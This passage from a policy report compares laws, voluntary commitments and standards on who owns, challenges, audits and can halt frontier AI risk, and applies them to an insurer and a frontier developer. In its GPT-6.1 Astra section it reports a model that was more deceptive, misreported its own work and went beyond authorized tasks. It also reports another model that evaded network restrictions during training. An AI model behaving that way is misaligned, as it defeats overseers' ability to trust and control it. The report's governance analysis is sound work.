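Davis Wright Tremaine describes detailed requirements for auditor competence, conflict-of-interest screening and publication of the report. DLA Piper (2026) summarizes other provisions, which give the auditor access to all necessary materials but require it to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

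SB 315's audit requirement is stronger than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, where a company can choose a scope that leaves out model training. The SB 315 audit covers compliance with the Act's framework requirements, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Those requirements concern frontier models, from risk assessment to internal use, so a developer could not reasonably limit the audit to its customer-support team.

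But the auditor still mostly checks the company against its own promises. If a developer's framework commits it to a review by the chief risk officer before every release, the auditor can ask for the written review of each model and check the dates. If the framework commits it only to "appropriate internal review", the auditor might accept a message in which the head of research approved her own model. According to Skadden, a framework must include practices to ensure that the company implements it, so a framework with no such practices would be open to criticism, though one with weak practices could be harder to fault.

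The audit does not create a third line either. An internal audit department can investigate at any time of year, follow up its own findings and attend board meetings, while an outside auditor may visit once a year. SB 315 gives the auditor no power to stop a release. A developer could meet the audit requirement with no internal auditors, which would leave its board without independent checks for most of the year.

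It is also unclear whether enough qualified auditors will exist by 2028. Several governments are working on this. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organizations that developers would hire for their audits. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. In autumn 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

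Licensing should help make auditors competent, but under the federal draft developers would still hire their own auditors, as companies do with certification bodies. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a quarter of its business.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Frontier developers promised to assign roles before any of these laws existed. On May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI.

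The sixth commitment is the one about roles. The companies agreed to keep developing and reviewing their internal accountability and governance frameworks, and to carry out their other commitments by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The mention of resources is useful, because a risk officer without staff cannot do much. But the wording covers almost any arrangement, including one in which a company gives its head of research every responsibility and a generous budget.

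In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. None of the three state laws contains such a direct commitment to stop. However, each company decides where its thresholds are and whether a model has reached them, and the commitments do not specify who inside the company makes that judgment. The commitment to stop is weaker if that person has also promised investors a launch date.

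Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks. A company with no outside auditor could meet this commitment by publicly disclosing that it has none.

### The four layers of the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

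The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team ensures that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
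3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that operate the controls, receives reports from them and from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

This looks a lot like the Three Lines Model, although the accord does not mention it. The people who operate the controls are the first line, and the board committee does part of the governing body's job.

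The internal team in the second layer is harder to place. The fourth layer refers to internal auditors, whom none of the first three mentions. These may be the second-layer team, which would make it a third line. But the team also has to ensure that the company fixes problems, which the IIA would leave to management. The accord would let a developer fill the team with internal auditors who answer to the board or with safety engineers who answer to the head of research, though the engineers would give the board much weaker assurance.

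If the team is a third line, the accord has no clear second line. All four layers concern whether the controls work as intended, and none makes anyone responsible for asking whether the intended level of protection is enough. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and it does. The internal team and the external auditor could both report that it works as intended. Somebody still has to decide whether 95% is enough for a model that can attack a power grid, and somebody else should be able to challenge that decision, but the accord assigns neither job.

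Its best feature is that the board committee hears from both the auditors and the people who run the controls, which would make it harder for a chief executive to soften bad news before it reaches the committee. None of the three state laws requires this reporting line. Even a committee made up entirely of outside directors may have limited independence if a founder controls the votes that elect them, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

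The accord does not give anyone the power to stop training or block a release. The committee's duty to ensure that problems are fixed might include delaying a release until they are, but a chief executive could equally argue that the company can fix them after launch.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

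### What has happened under the accord

The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3, members of the task force met representatives of the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement, which gives two deadlines:

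| Date | What the companies agreed or aim to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The order of these steps is a little awkward. An auditor needs criteria to give assurance, but the companies plan to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for their controls. The board committee could meet on the day the standards are due, when it would have very little compliance to review. For the first few months, the auditors will probably advise on what the standards should be, and some may later have to audit controls they helped design.

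The statement also says that the internal team and the external auditor monitor "model safety", whereas in the accord they check whether the controls work. This may just be loose wording, but a firm that did the everyday monitoring could not independently audit that monitoring.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that audits still have no completion date and that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could hire an auditor on December 30 and receive its first report a year later.

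The accord leaves open whether its commitments should become law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes many of the same principles, such as internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. If the act passed, a developer that had set up a serious audit function for the accord would have less to change than one that had hired an auditor mainly to meet the deadline.

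### Guidance for developers

NIST's voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), covers the same kind of model as these laws. It concerns general-purpose models that people could deliberately use to cause serious harm, for example by developing a biological weapon. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

The draft covers what a developer should do in more detail than who should do it. It recommends that a developer anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and make sure it has managed that risk before deployment. This implies that someone decides whether the risk is low enough. A company that wants independent scrutiny of that decision can combine the draft with NIST's Playbook, which suggests putting developers and testers under separate managers.

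*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), from SaferAI, goes much further on roles. It adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and its four components are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

The roles closely follow the three lines model. The first line is the risk owners in management, who make the decisions and are accountable for them. The second line advises and challenges management, with support from a senior risk officer. The third line is internal audit, which outside auditors can supplement. The board oversees all three lines. This structure separates challenge from assurance, which the White House accord does not clearly do.

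The framework also gives the people in these roles specific thresholds to argue about. The developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then translates that into thresholds for key risk indicators and key control indicators. For the model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, the risk indicator might be the share of test networks it can break into, and the control indicator might be the share of malicious requests its safeguards block. The developer might decide in advance that if the model can break into 20% of the networks, the safeguards must block 99.9% of the requests.

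If the safeguards blocked only 95%, the head of research could not simply declare that the controls were working as intended. The risk officer could point to the figure the company had set, and internal audit could check how the testers had measured the 95%. Under the framework, the developer should then pause development until the controls are good enough. This is better than a general duty to manage risk, but it depends on sensible thresholds. Nobody knows precisely how a score on test networks translates into real-world harm.

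SaferAI also wants developers to do as much of this work as possible before the final training run. The second line would then get involved early, as NIST also suggests, and could help set the thresholds before the company has paid for the training run.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It is also voluntary. Its governance stage, one of six, covers internal governance, transparency and outside oversight, emergency controls, and regular policy updates.

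Its most distinctive feature is a pair of thresholds for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable level of risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can deploy it routinely and monitor it. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

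The yellow line is a useful addition to the Seoul approach because it gives risk staff a reason to step in before anyone considers stopping the project. A researcher who reports that a model has crossed a red line may be ending two years of her colleagues' work, and she will be under pressure to run the test again. Reporting that it has crossed a yellow line is easier, and more people will then be watching the model by the time it approaches the red line.

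### The five questions compared

The table shows whether each document assigns a role to someone. "Promised" means companies signed a voluntary commitment. The table leaves out NIST's draft and the Chinese framework, which focus more on tasks and thresholds than on positions.

| Document | Who sets direction? | Who owns the risk? | Who challenges? | Who gives assurance, and to whom? | Who can stop the work? |
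|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent, but a channel for staff concerns is required | Absent; the developer describes its use of third parties | Absent |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SB 315 (Illinois, audits from January 2028) | Absent | Absent | Absent, but a channel for staff concerns is required | Required: an outside auditor, with a published report | Absent |
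| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Absent | Promised in general terms | Absent | Absent; companies explain any outside involvement | Promised as a rule, but with no person named |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Promised in part: a board committee oversees the controls | Promised in part: teams operate the controls | Unclear | Promised: an internal team and an outside auditor, reporting to a board committee | Absent |
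| SaferAI framework (2025) | Suggested: management, with board oversight | Suggested: named risk owners | Suggested: a risk officer and advisers | Suggested: internal audit and outside auditors | Suggested as a rule: hold development if controls fall short |

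## How would the documents treat the same decision at an insurer and at a frontier developer?

An insurer deciding whether to use a purchased AI model would find plenty of advice about roles in these documents but few duties. A frontier developer deciding whether to release its own model would find much the same advice. If it has signed the EU code, it has also committed to go ahead only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The documents don't make clear in either case which person outside the team that wants to go ahead could stop the use or release.

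This section applies ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the IIA's AI auditing framework, GAO's framework and the EU code to two cases. None of the five discusses either case, so the answers are interpretations, and the issuing bodies might disagree with parts of them. In the tables, "required" means required of an organization that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or has signed the code.

### An insurer buys a claims model

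Suppose an insurer with 3,000 employees wants to buy a model that sorts home-insurance claims. The model marks each claim for immediate payment, a claims handler or the fraud investigators, and the head of claims expects it to save a lot of money. The insurer tests it on 5,000 past claims that turned out to be honest. The model sends 300 of them to the fraud investigators, whereas the insurer's own staff had sent 100.

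| Document | Who owns the risk? | Who challenges the owner? | Who gives assurance, and to whom? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required: designated management | Absent | Required: an impartial internal auditor, to relevant managers | Suggested: whoever signs off deployment |
| NIST framework | Suggested: executive leadership | Suggested: experts with the standing to change decisions | Suggested: assessors who did not build the model; no recipient named | Suggested: someone with responsibility for switching it off; no position named |
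| IIA framework | Suggested: an executive | Suggested: risk management and compliance | Suggested: internal audit, to the board and management | Absent |
| GAO framework | Suggested: a clearly defined role, which the insurer chooses | Absent | Suggested: criteria for an auditor; no recipient named | Suggested: someone with delegated authority; no position named |
| EU code | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

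The insurer does not train general-purpose models, so the EU code does not apply to it. GAO audits public bodies, so a private insurer would use GAO's practices only as a guide. The table leaves out any requirements that insurance regulators may have.

If the insurer did only what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, the head of claims could accept the remaining risk of her own project, much as the head of radiology does at Hospital B. The suggestions in the other documents would produce a much better arrangement, in which the chief operating officer could own the risk, the chief risk officer could give an opinion on the 300 claims before anyone signed a contract, and internal audit could report to the board on the quality of the trial.

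The Playbook also has useful advice on the decision itself. In one outcome under NIST's *Manage*, the part about responding to risks, the organization determines whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. In another, it considers alternatives that do not use AI. The insurer might find that hiring six more claims handlers would speed up payments nearly as much without putting another 200 honest customers under suspicion.

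### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The company had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where it would handle complex tasks with less human help.

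In the tests, the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify.

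Much less is known about how OpenAI reached the decision. These accounts do not identify who made it, and Jain may have made it, recommended it or only explained it. They also do not show whether anyone argued for releasing the model, or whether the board or an internal auditor took part. "The bar" may have been a threshold that OpenAI wrote down before the tests or a judgment it made afterwards. OpenAI's own documents may describe how it normally approves releases, but that would not establish who did what in September.

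The second table therefore shows how the documents would apply to any frontier developer in this position that, like OpenAI, has signed the EU code. It does not describe OpenAI's actual arrangements.

| Document | Who owns the risk? | Who challenges the owner? | Who gives assurance, and to whom? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, if its scope covers releases | Required: designated management | Absent | Required: an impartial internal auditor, to relevant managers | Suggested: whoever signs off the release |
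| NIST framework | Suggested: executive leadership | Suggested: testers with their own manager, and red teams | Suggested: outside assessors or staff who were not front-line developers; no recipient named | Suggested: a halt if risks are catastrophic; no position named |
| IIA framework | Suggested: an executive | Suggested: risk management and compliance | Suggested: internal audit, to the board and management | Absent |
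| GAO framework | Suggested: a clearly defined role, which the developer chooses | Absent | Suggested: criteria for an auditor; no recipient named | Suggested: someone with delegated authority; no position named |
| EU code | Required: a defined owner. Suggested: the head of research or product | Required: someone to support and monitor. Suggested: an executive outside research and product | Required: an internal provider, and an external one as appropriate, to the board or another independent body | Required: no release unless risks are acceptable; no position named |

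The developer's first four rows are almost the same as the insurer's, although the insurer is buying software to sort claims and the developer is deciding whether to release one of the world's most capable models. Nearly all the developer's additional duties come from the code.

The code would also affect how the developer treats the test results. The text published by the Future of Life Institute names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that a signatory must always assess, and lists deception among the sources of that risk. A signatory would therefore have to consider a model's increased deceptiveness when assessing systemic risk, not only when judging the quality of the product.

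### Evidence from a supplier

The insurer can ask the company that sells the model for evidence. Under *Govern*, NIST's Playbook suggests that buyers set policies on what they need to know about a supplier's training data, algorithms, assumptions and limitations. NIST has matched this part of its framework to ISO/IEC 42001's advice on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities, so an insurer that follows one will have done much of the work the other calls for. The insurer could also negotiate the right to audit that the IIA recommends, or the access to data and models that GAO suggests for public agencies.

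The supplier may refuse, or its evidence may not cover what the insurer needs to know. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, warns that developers may not be open about how they measured risk, and that their measures may not match those of the organization using the system. The supplier might truthfully advertise that its model sorts 94% of claims correctly, even though the model sends 300 of 5,000 honest customers to the fraud investigators. The insurer can find this out in its own trial, without access to the supplier's code. If the supplier will not fix the problem, the insurer can buy a different model or carry on without one.

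A frontier developer has no such supplier and can find it hard to produce its own evidence, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. If a model sometimes misreports what it has done, testers who rely on its reports may miss the worst cases. The EU code requires signatories to use testing methods that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming.

The code also requires tests by qualified outsiders who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. It makes exceptions if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or safer. The second exception would be hard to claim for a model more deceptive than its predecessor.

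According to the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a developer had started a new round of outside tests on September 28, it would have taken until about October 23, leaving little room for an October release. The insurer can run its trial for as long as it likes, since nobody outside the company is waiting for it to buy the model.

The two cases could also be connected. Suppose the insurer's supplier had built its claims model on an OpenAI model and had planned to switch to GPT-6.1 Astra. The insurer's software might then have written to customers without anyone's permission. NIST suggests that organizations monitor the pre-trained models they build on, and that suppliers tell buyers about the remaining risks. But the insurer's contract would be with the supplier, so the insurer would have no say in whether OpenAI released the model.

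### Whose goals determine the acceptable risk

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". That risk includes harm to individuals and society, but NIST leaves the organization to decide how much is acceptable. One of the framework's outcomes is that the organization shows that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organization's tolerance. If the insurer set its limit at 400 wrongly suspected customers in 5,000, the claims model would be within it.

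This approach is reasonable for many of an insurer's decisions. Paying most customers a week earlier may be worth some additional mistakes, and a wrongly suspected customer can complain or move to another insurer. But the people a frontier model might harm may never have dealt with its developer, and they cannot avoid the risk by taking their business elsewhere.

The developer's goals can also favour the behaviour that makes a model dangerous. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to balance making it more persistent against keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorized things. The model was meant to do harder work with less supervision, and a model that carries on without asking may serve that purpose well. An assessment against the product's goals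 alone could therefore have favoured releasing it. NIST also wants developers to weigh the risks, but it lets them decide how much weight the risks should have.

The EU code starts from risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. A signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which narrows the difference. But the signatory has to add a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and explain to the AI Office why the risks of any model it releases are acceptable.

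For loss of control, the code requires a signatory to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, but including its tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, is optional. This is a weakness in a case like this one, because the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was largely one of tendencies. If a developer's tiers covered only capabilities, a new model could be more deceptive than the last one without reaching a higher tier. The developer would still have to consider the test results, but a risk officer who wanted to delay the release could not cite an agreed limit.

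### Duties before deployment

A claims model cannot delay anyone's payment until the insurer connects it to its systems, so the insurer can do most of its checking before deployment. NIST (2023) advises deciding whether to commission or deploy a system based on its risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context, with input from a broad set of interested parties. For the insurer, those parties might include claims handlers, fraud investigators and customers.

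A frontier model can cause trouble while it is still in training. On September 20, a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A committee that met only before releases would not have helped. Someone on duty needed the authority to halt the run, and Mint does not identify who had it.

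The general documents all cover development to some extent, although a company could exclude it from the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NIST is the most direct, advising that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when catastrophic risks are present. This is only advice, and NIST acknowledges that its framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not worked out how to set a risk tolerance, which is probably the case for frontier models.

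Signatories of the EU code commit to continue development only if the systemic risks are acceptable. This commitment also covers a company's own use of its models, so cancelling a public release may not be enough to meet it. Signatories also run lighter tests at chosen points during a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training, but the full assessment can wait until shortly before release.

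A decision to shelve a model produces less documentation than a decision to release one. A signatory that releases a model must report to the AI Office how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The report is due by the time of release, so a signatory that never releases the model may never have to write it. It must still record its key decisions about systemic risk, and the AI Office can ask for those records.

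### Authority to stop

At the insurer, the head of claims and her superiors can stop the project, but they also want the savings. NIST suggests that an organization assign responsibility for deactivating a system, and lists situations that may call for deactivation, such as risks above the organization's tolerance or a danger that nobody can fix in time. The insurer could easily give this responsibility to its chief risk officer. If the chief risk officer switched the model off, claims handlers would sort the claims by hand, as they did before, until the supplier fixed it.

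Stopping a release costs a frontier developer much more than it costs an insurer. OpenAI announced its decision the day before its annual developer conference, with the launch planned for the following month. Under that kind of pressure, people are less likely to stop a release if nobody has clearly given them the power to do so.

The EU code is the only one of the five documents that commits developers to stopping, but it gives no veto to the executive who monitors risk management. A developer could add one by stating in its safety framework that every release needs that executive's written agreement and that only the board can overrule a refusal. The veto might sometimes delay a model that was safe enough, which is a reason to let the board overrule it.

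OpenAI could have reached the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in several ways. Jain may have had a veto, the chief executive may have decided after hearing Jain's advice, or the product team may have concluded that customers would not want an assistant that misreports its work. OpenAI clearly could stop a release in September 2026, but the public accounts do not show whether anyone could have stopped it over the objections of the people in charge of the launch.

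## Do organizational AI standards fit frontier developers?

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are fairly good guides to assigning responsibility within a frontier developer, but they give little help in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Researchers who have compared general risk-management standards with frontier practice mostly want to combine the two. The European Commission has declined to use ISO/IEC 42001 for one part of the AI Act, but its reasons apply as much to other AI developers, such as makers of X-ray software, as to frontier developers such as OpenAI.

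### The case that they fit

Both documents explicitly cover developers. ISO/IEC intends its standard to help organizations "develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly", and neither document exempts companies with unusually capable models.

The duties about roles are also generic enough to apply to almost any company. The developer with 2,000 employees that is about to release a model very good at finding weaknesses in software needs a manager to accept the remaining risk, someone to check whether staff followed the procedures, and enough people and money for both jobs. A hospital that buys X-ray software has the same needs. If the developer was a small research group three years ago, it may never have written down who decides what, and even a basic standard would make it do so.

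Outsiders can also audit these duties, whereas they cannot check a developer's general claim that it takes safety seriously. For example, if a developer seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers model releases, an auditor can ask which manager accepted the remaining risk of a new model and when.

Finally, the documents connect AI risk to arrangements directors already know. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the three lines said their organization followed them. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%. A director who joined the developer's board from a bank, for example, would know what a head of internal audit does and what to ask.

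Popularity is only weak evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole helps organizations reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, in a study of multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But that study had only 37 respondents and measured perceptions rather than actual risk. Schuett adds that results from other industries may not carry over to AI companies, which concentrate on research and whose technology has broader risks. The main reasons to borrow established governance are therefore that it is sensible and available.

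### Models without a single intended use

Critics object that the general documents assume an AI system has a specific purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and lists the unsolved problems. It concludes that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, "primarily address narrow AI systems", meaning systems built for particular tasks.

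The texts partly support this. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, and NIST's map function starts from the setting in which people will use a system. A hospital can state the purpose of its X-ray software in one sentence, but a frontier developer's customers may use the same model to write essays, fix software and ask about their symptoms. The most dangerous uses are ones the developer would forbid. Ziosi and colleagues say developers have to look beyond intended uses, but methods for anticipating misuse are immature and most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

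However, neither document prevents a developer from doing this. The developer can describe the purpose as general help with text and code, and include misuse in the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It is hard to know when that assessment is complete. An auditor at the hospital can compare the list of risks with the software's one purpose, but an auditor at the developer might find 40 misuse scenarios listed and have no way to tell whether there should have been 400.

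Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organization determines its role, such as producer or customer, and may have several. Ziosi and colleagues raise the related objection that frontier AI blurs these roles, because companies such as Google both build models and sell services based on them, and customers retrain models for their own purposes. They find little guidance on where one company's responsibility should end when a product combines parts from several suppliers.

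Suppose a software company retrains the developer's model to handle insurance claims, and the retraining makes the model more willing to help with fraud. The developer may think the software company is now responsible for testing the model, while the software company assumes the developer has already tested it. ISO/IEC 42001's optional control on dividing responsibilities applies to this case, but the standard does not specify how to divide the work of testing a retrained model.

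### Limits on acceptable risk

Both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework let the organization decide how much risk to accept. In some other dangerous industries, an outside body sets the limit. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

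These numbers help people whose job is to challenge managers. A safety engineer at an aircraft maker can tell her boss that his design fails a limit neither of them chose. But the chief risk officer at the AI developer can usually point only to a limit the company set itself and can change.

Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework contains any. This is a gap, but a weak reason to criticize these two documents in particular, because even the EU code lets each signatory write its own criteria for acceptable risk.

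Adding capability thresholds to an international standard might not help much. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO reviews its standards only every five years. A threshold based on the models of 2023 could therefore still be in force in 2028. Capability is also only a proxy for risk. For example, the likely harm from a model that can attack networks also depends on who wants to attack networks and how well the owners have protected them.

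Letting developers choose their own criteria can also make it harder for any one company to notice risk building up across the industry. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Suppose four developers take turns releasing models, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after 20 releases the total danger might be much greater. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic in their 2026 review. An internal auditor who compared each release with her company's criteria would find nothing wrong.

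### Training and internal use

Another objection is that the general documents say little about dangers that arise before a model is released. NIST advises stopping development when risks are catastrophic, but neither document describes who should monitor a training run overnight or what that person is authorized to do.

The general approach may, however, fit frontier developers better for internal use than for public releases. Ziosi and colleagues (2025) suggest that a company may be able to consider a system's scope and context for internal deployments, where these are well defined. If the developer's engineers use an unreleased model to write code, the company knows who is using it, what for, and which computers the model can reach. It can then name an owner and assess the risks much as the hospital does with its X-ray software. Because a frontier developer deploys its own models, advice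 written for deployers can be useful to it.

Training is harder to manage this way. Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and unnoticed, during development and after release. A risk assessment that was accurate when training started may therefore be wrong a month later. The developer could repeat the assessment during training, but would have to decide for itself how often to do so and who could interrupt the run.

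Critics can also point to the shortage of auditors who understand advanced AI. That shortage limits what a certificate can show about a frontier developer, but it would limit audits against a purpose-built standard just as much.

### What comparisons with frontier frameworks found

Ziosi and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards, including ISO 31000, which covers risk in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also used safety standards, including one for medical devices. The comparison covers each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibilities to dealing with the risk that remains after safeguards.

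They deliberately did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because a management system covers more than risk. Their results bear on it only indirectly, through ideas it shares with the other standards, such as making top management responsible. The main differences they found were these:

| Subject | Risk-management standards | Developers' frameworks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management is accountable, and separate bodies oversee it | A named officer or group is often responsible; some frameworks hint at separate oversight |
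| Resources | The organization must allocate enough | Mostly unclear or not mentioned |
| Serious incidents | The general standards do not explicitly cover reporting them | Some frameworks include reporting procedures |
| Outside testing | Rarely mentioned | Some frameworks provide for it, to differing extents |
| Finding risks | A process for identifying them | Mostly a list chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks |
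| Limits | Based on likelihood and severity, often with numbers in high-risk industries | Mostly descriptions of dangerous capabilities, with little explanation of the choice |

The older standards are stronger on accountability, while the developers' frameworks are more specific about the dangers. A risk officer could use the standards to support a request for more staff, and her company's framework to identify particular capabilities to test for.

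Neither set of documents gives much guidance on how to assign responsibility for frontier AI in companies with different structures. At Anthropic, frontier models are the main product, so its chief executive can reasonably be expected to know about each major release. Google sells many other things, and its "top management" could mean the head of its AI laboratory or the executives who run the whole company. Calling both arrangements "top management responsibility" would hide a large difference in how much attention the responsible person can give to one model.

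The researchers recommend that future standards for frontier AI give top management ultimate responsibility, clearly separate management from oversight, and specify who takes part in risk decisions and how outside experts inform those decisions. This is close to what the EU code now does for its signatories. However, the researchers relied on published documents, and they acknowledge that developers may do some of the missing work internally.

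The 2026 review gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty comes from the standards themselves. It lists ten open problems in planning how to manage risk, and classifies five as misalignment with established risk management or challenges to it, and five as failures to apply widely accepted methods. On this count, half the problems would remain even if every developer followed existing best practice. The count does not measure how serious each problem is, though, and "misalignment" does not always mean that the older standard is at fault. For acceptable risk, the established approach of considering likelihood and severity is arguably better than what frontier developers do.

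The 2026 review also leaves out risk governance to keep its scope manageable. It is good evidence about methods for assessing frontier AI, but it gives a developer very little help in deciding whether internal audit should report to the board.

### Adapting the general documents

Some researchers have tried to adapt established practice to frontier AI. SaferAI's framework, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), starts from the view that companies' current approaches often lack the systematic rigor of other high-risk industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* takes a similar approach, grading the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria derived from established risk management. People can evidently turn the older principles into questions specific enough to put to a frontier developer, though a good score would not prove that the developer's models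 are safe.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a group associated with the University of California, Berkeley, have adapted the NIST framework into a risk-management standards profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models, which are models that others can adapt to many tasks. Ziosi and colleagues count this profile and SaferAI's framework among the proposals that build, at least indirectly, on both risk-management standards and developers' safety frameworks, but often don't make explicit how the two are related.

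The Berkeley profile adapts the NIST framework for companies that train general-purpose models, which suggests that the framework's general structure is worth keeping but needs more detail on these models. There would have been little reason to write the profile if the framework were already specific enough, and the group would have been better off starting again if it were useless to these companies.

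### Why Europe wrote its own quality standard

The European Union faced a similar choice about ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as some medical software. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate because it already covered AI management.

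Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, compared the standards then under consideration with the requirements of the proposed Act. They found that international standards already covered some of these requirements, and that European standards were planned for many of the remaining gaps.

After the EU adopted the AI Act, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) examined the final law and the Commission's request for standards. The JRC's 2024 paper, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act.

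The JRC researchers say that international standards tend to focus on the objectives of organizations that use AI, whereas the Act focuses on risks to individuals. A fault that inconveniences a few hundred patients might barely affect a hospital's goals but still matter a great deal under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organizations to assess how their AI affects people, so the difference is one of emphasis.

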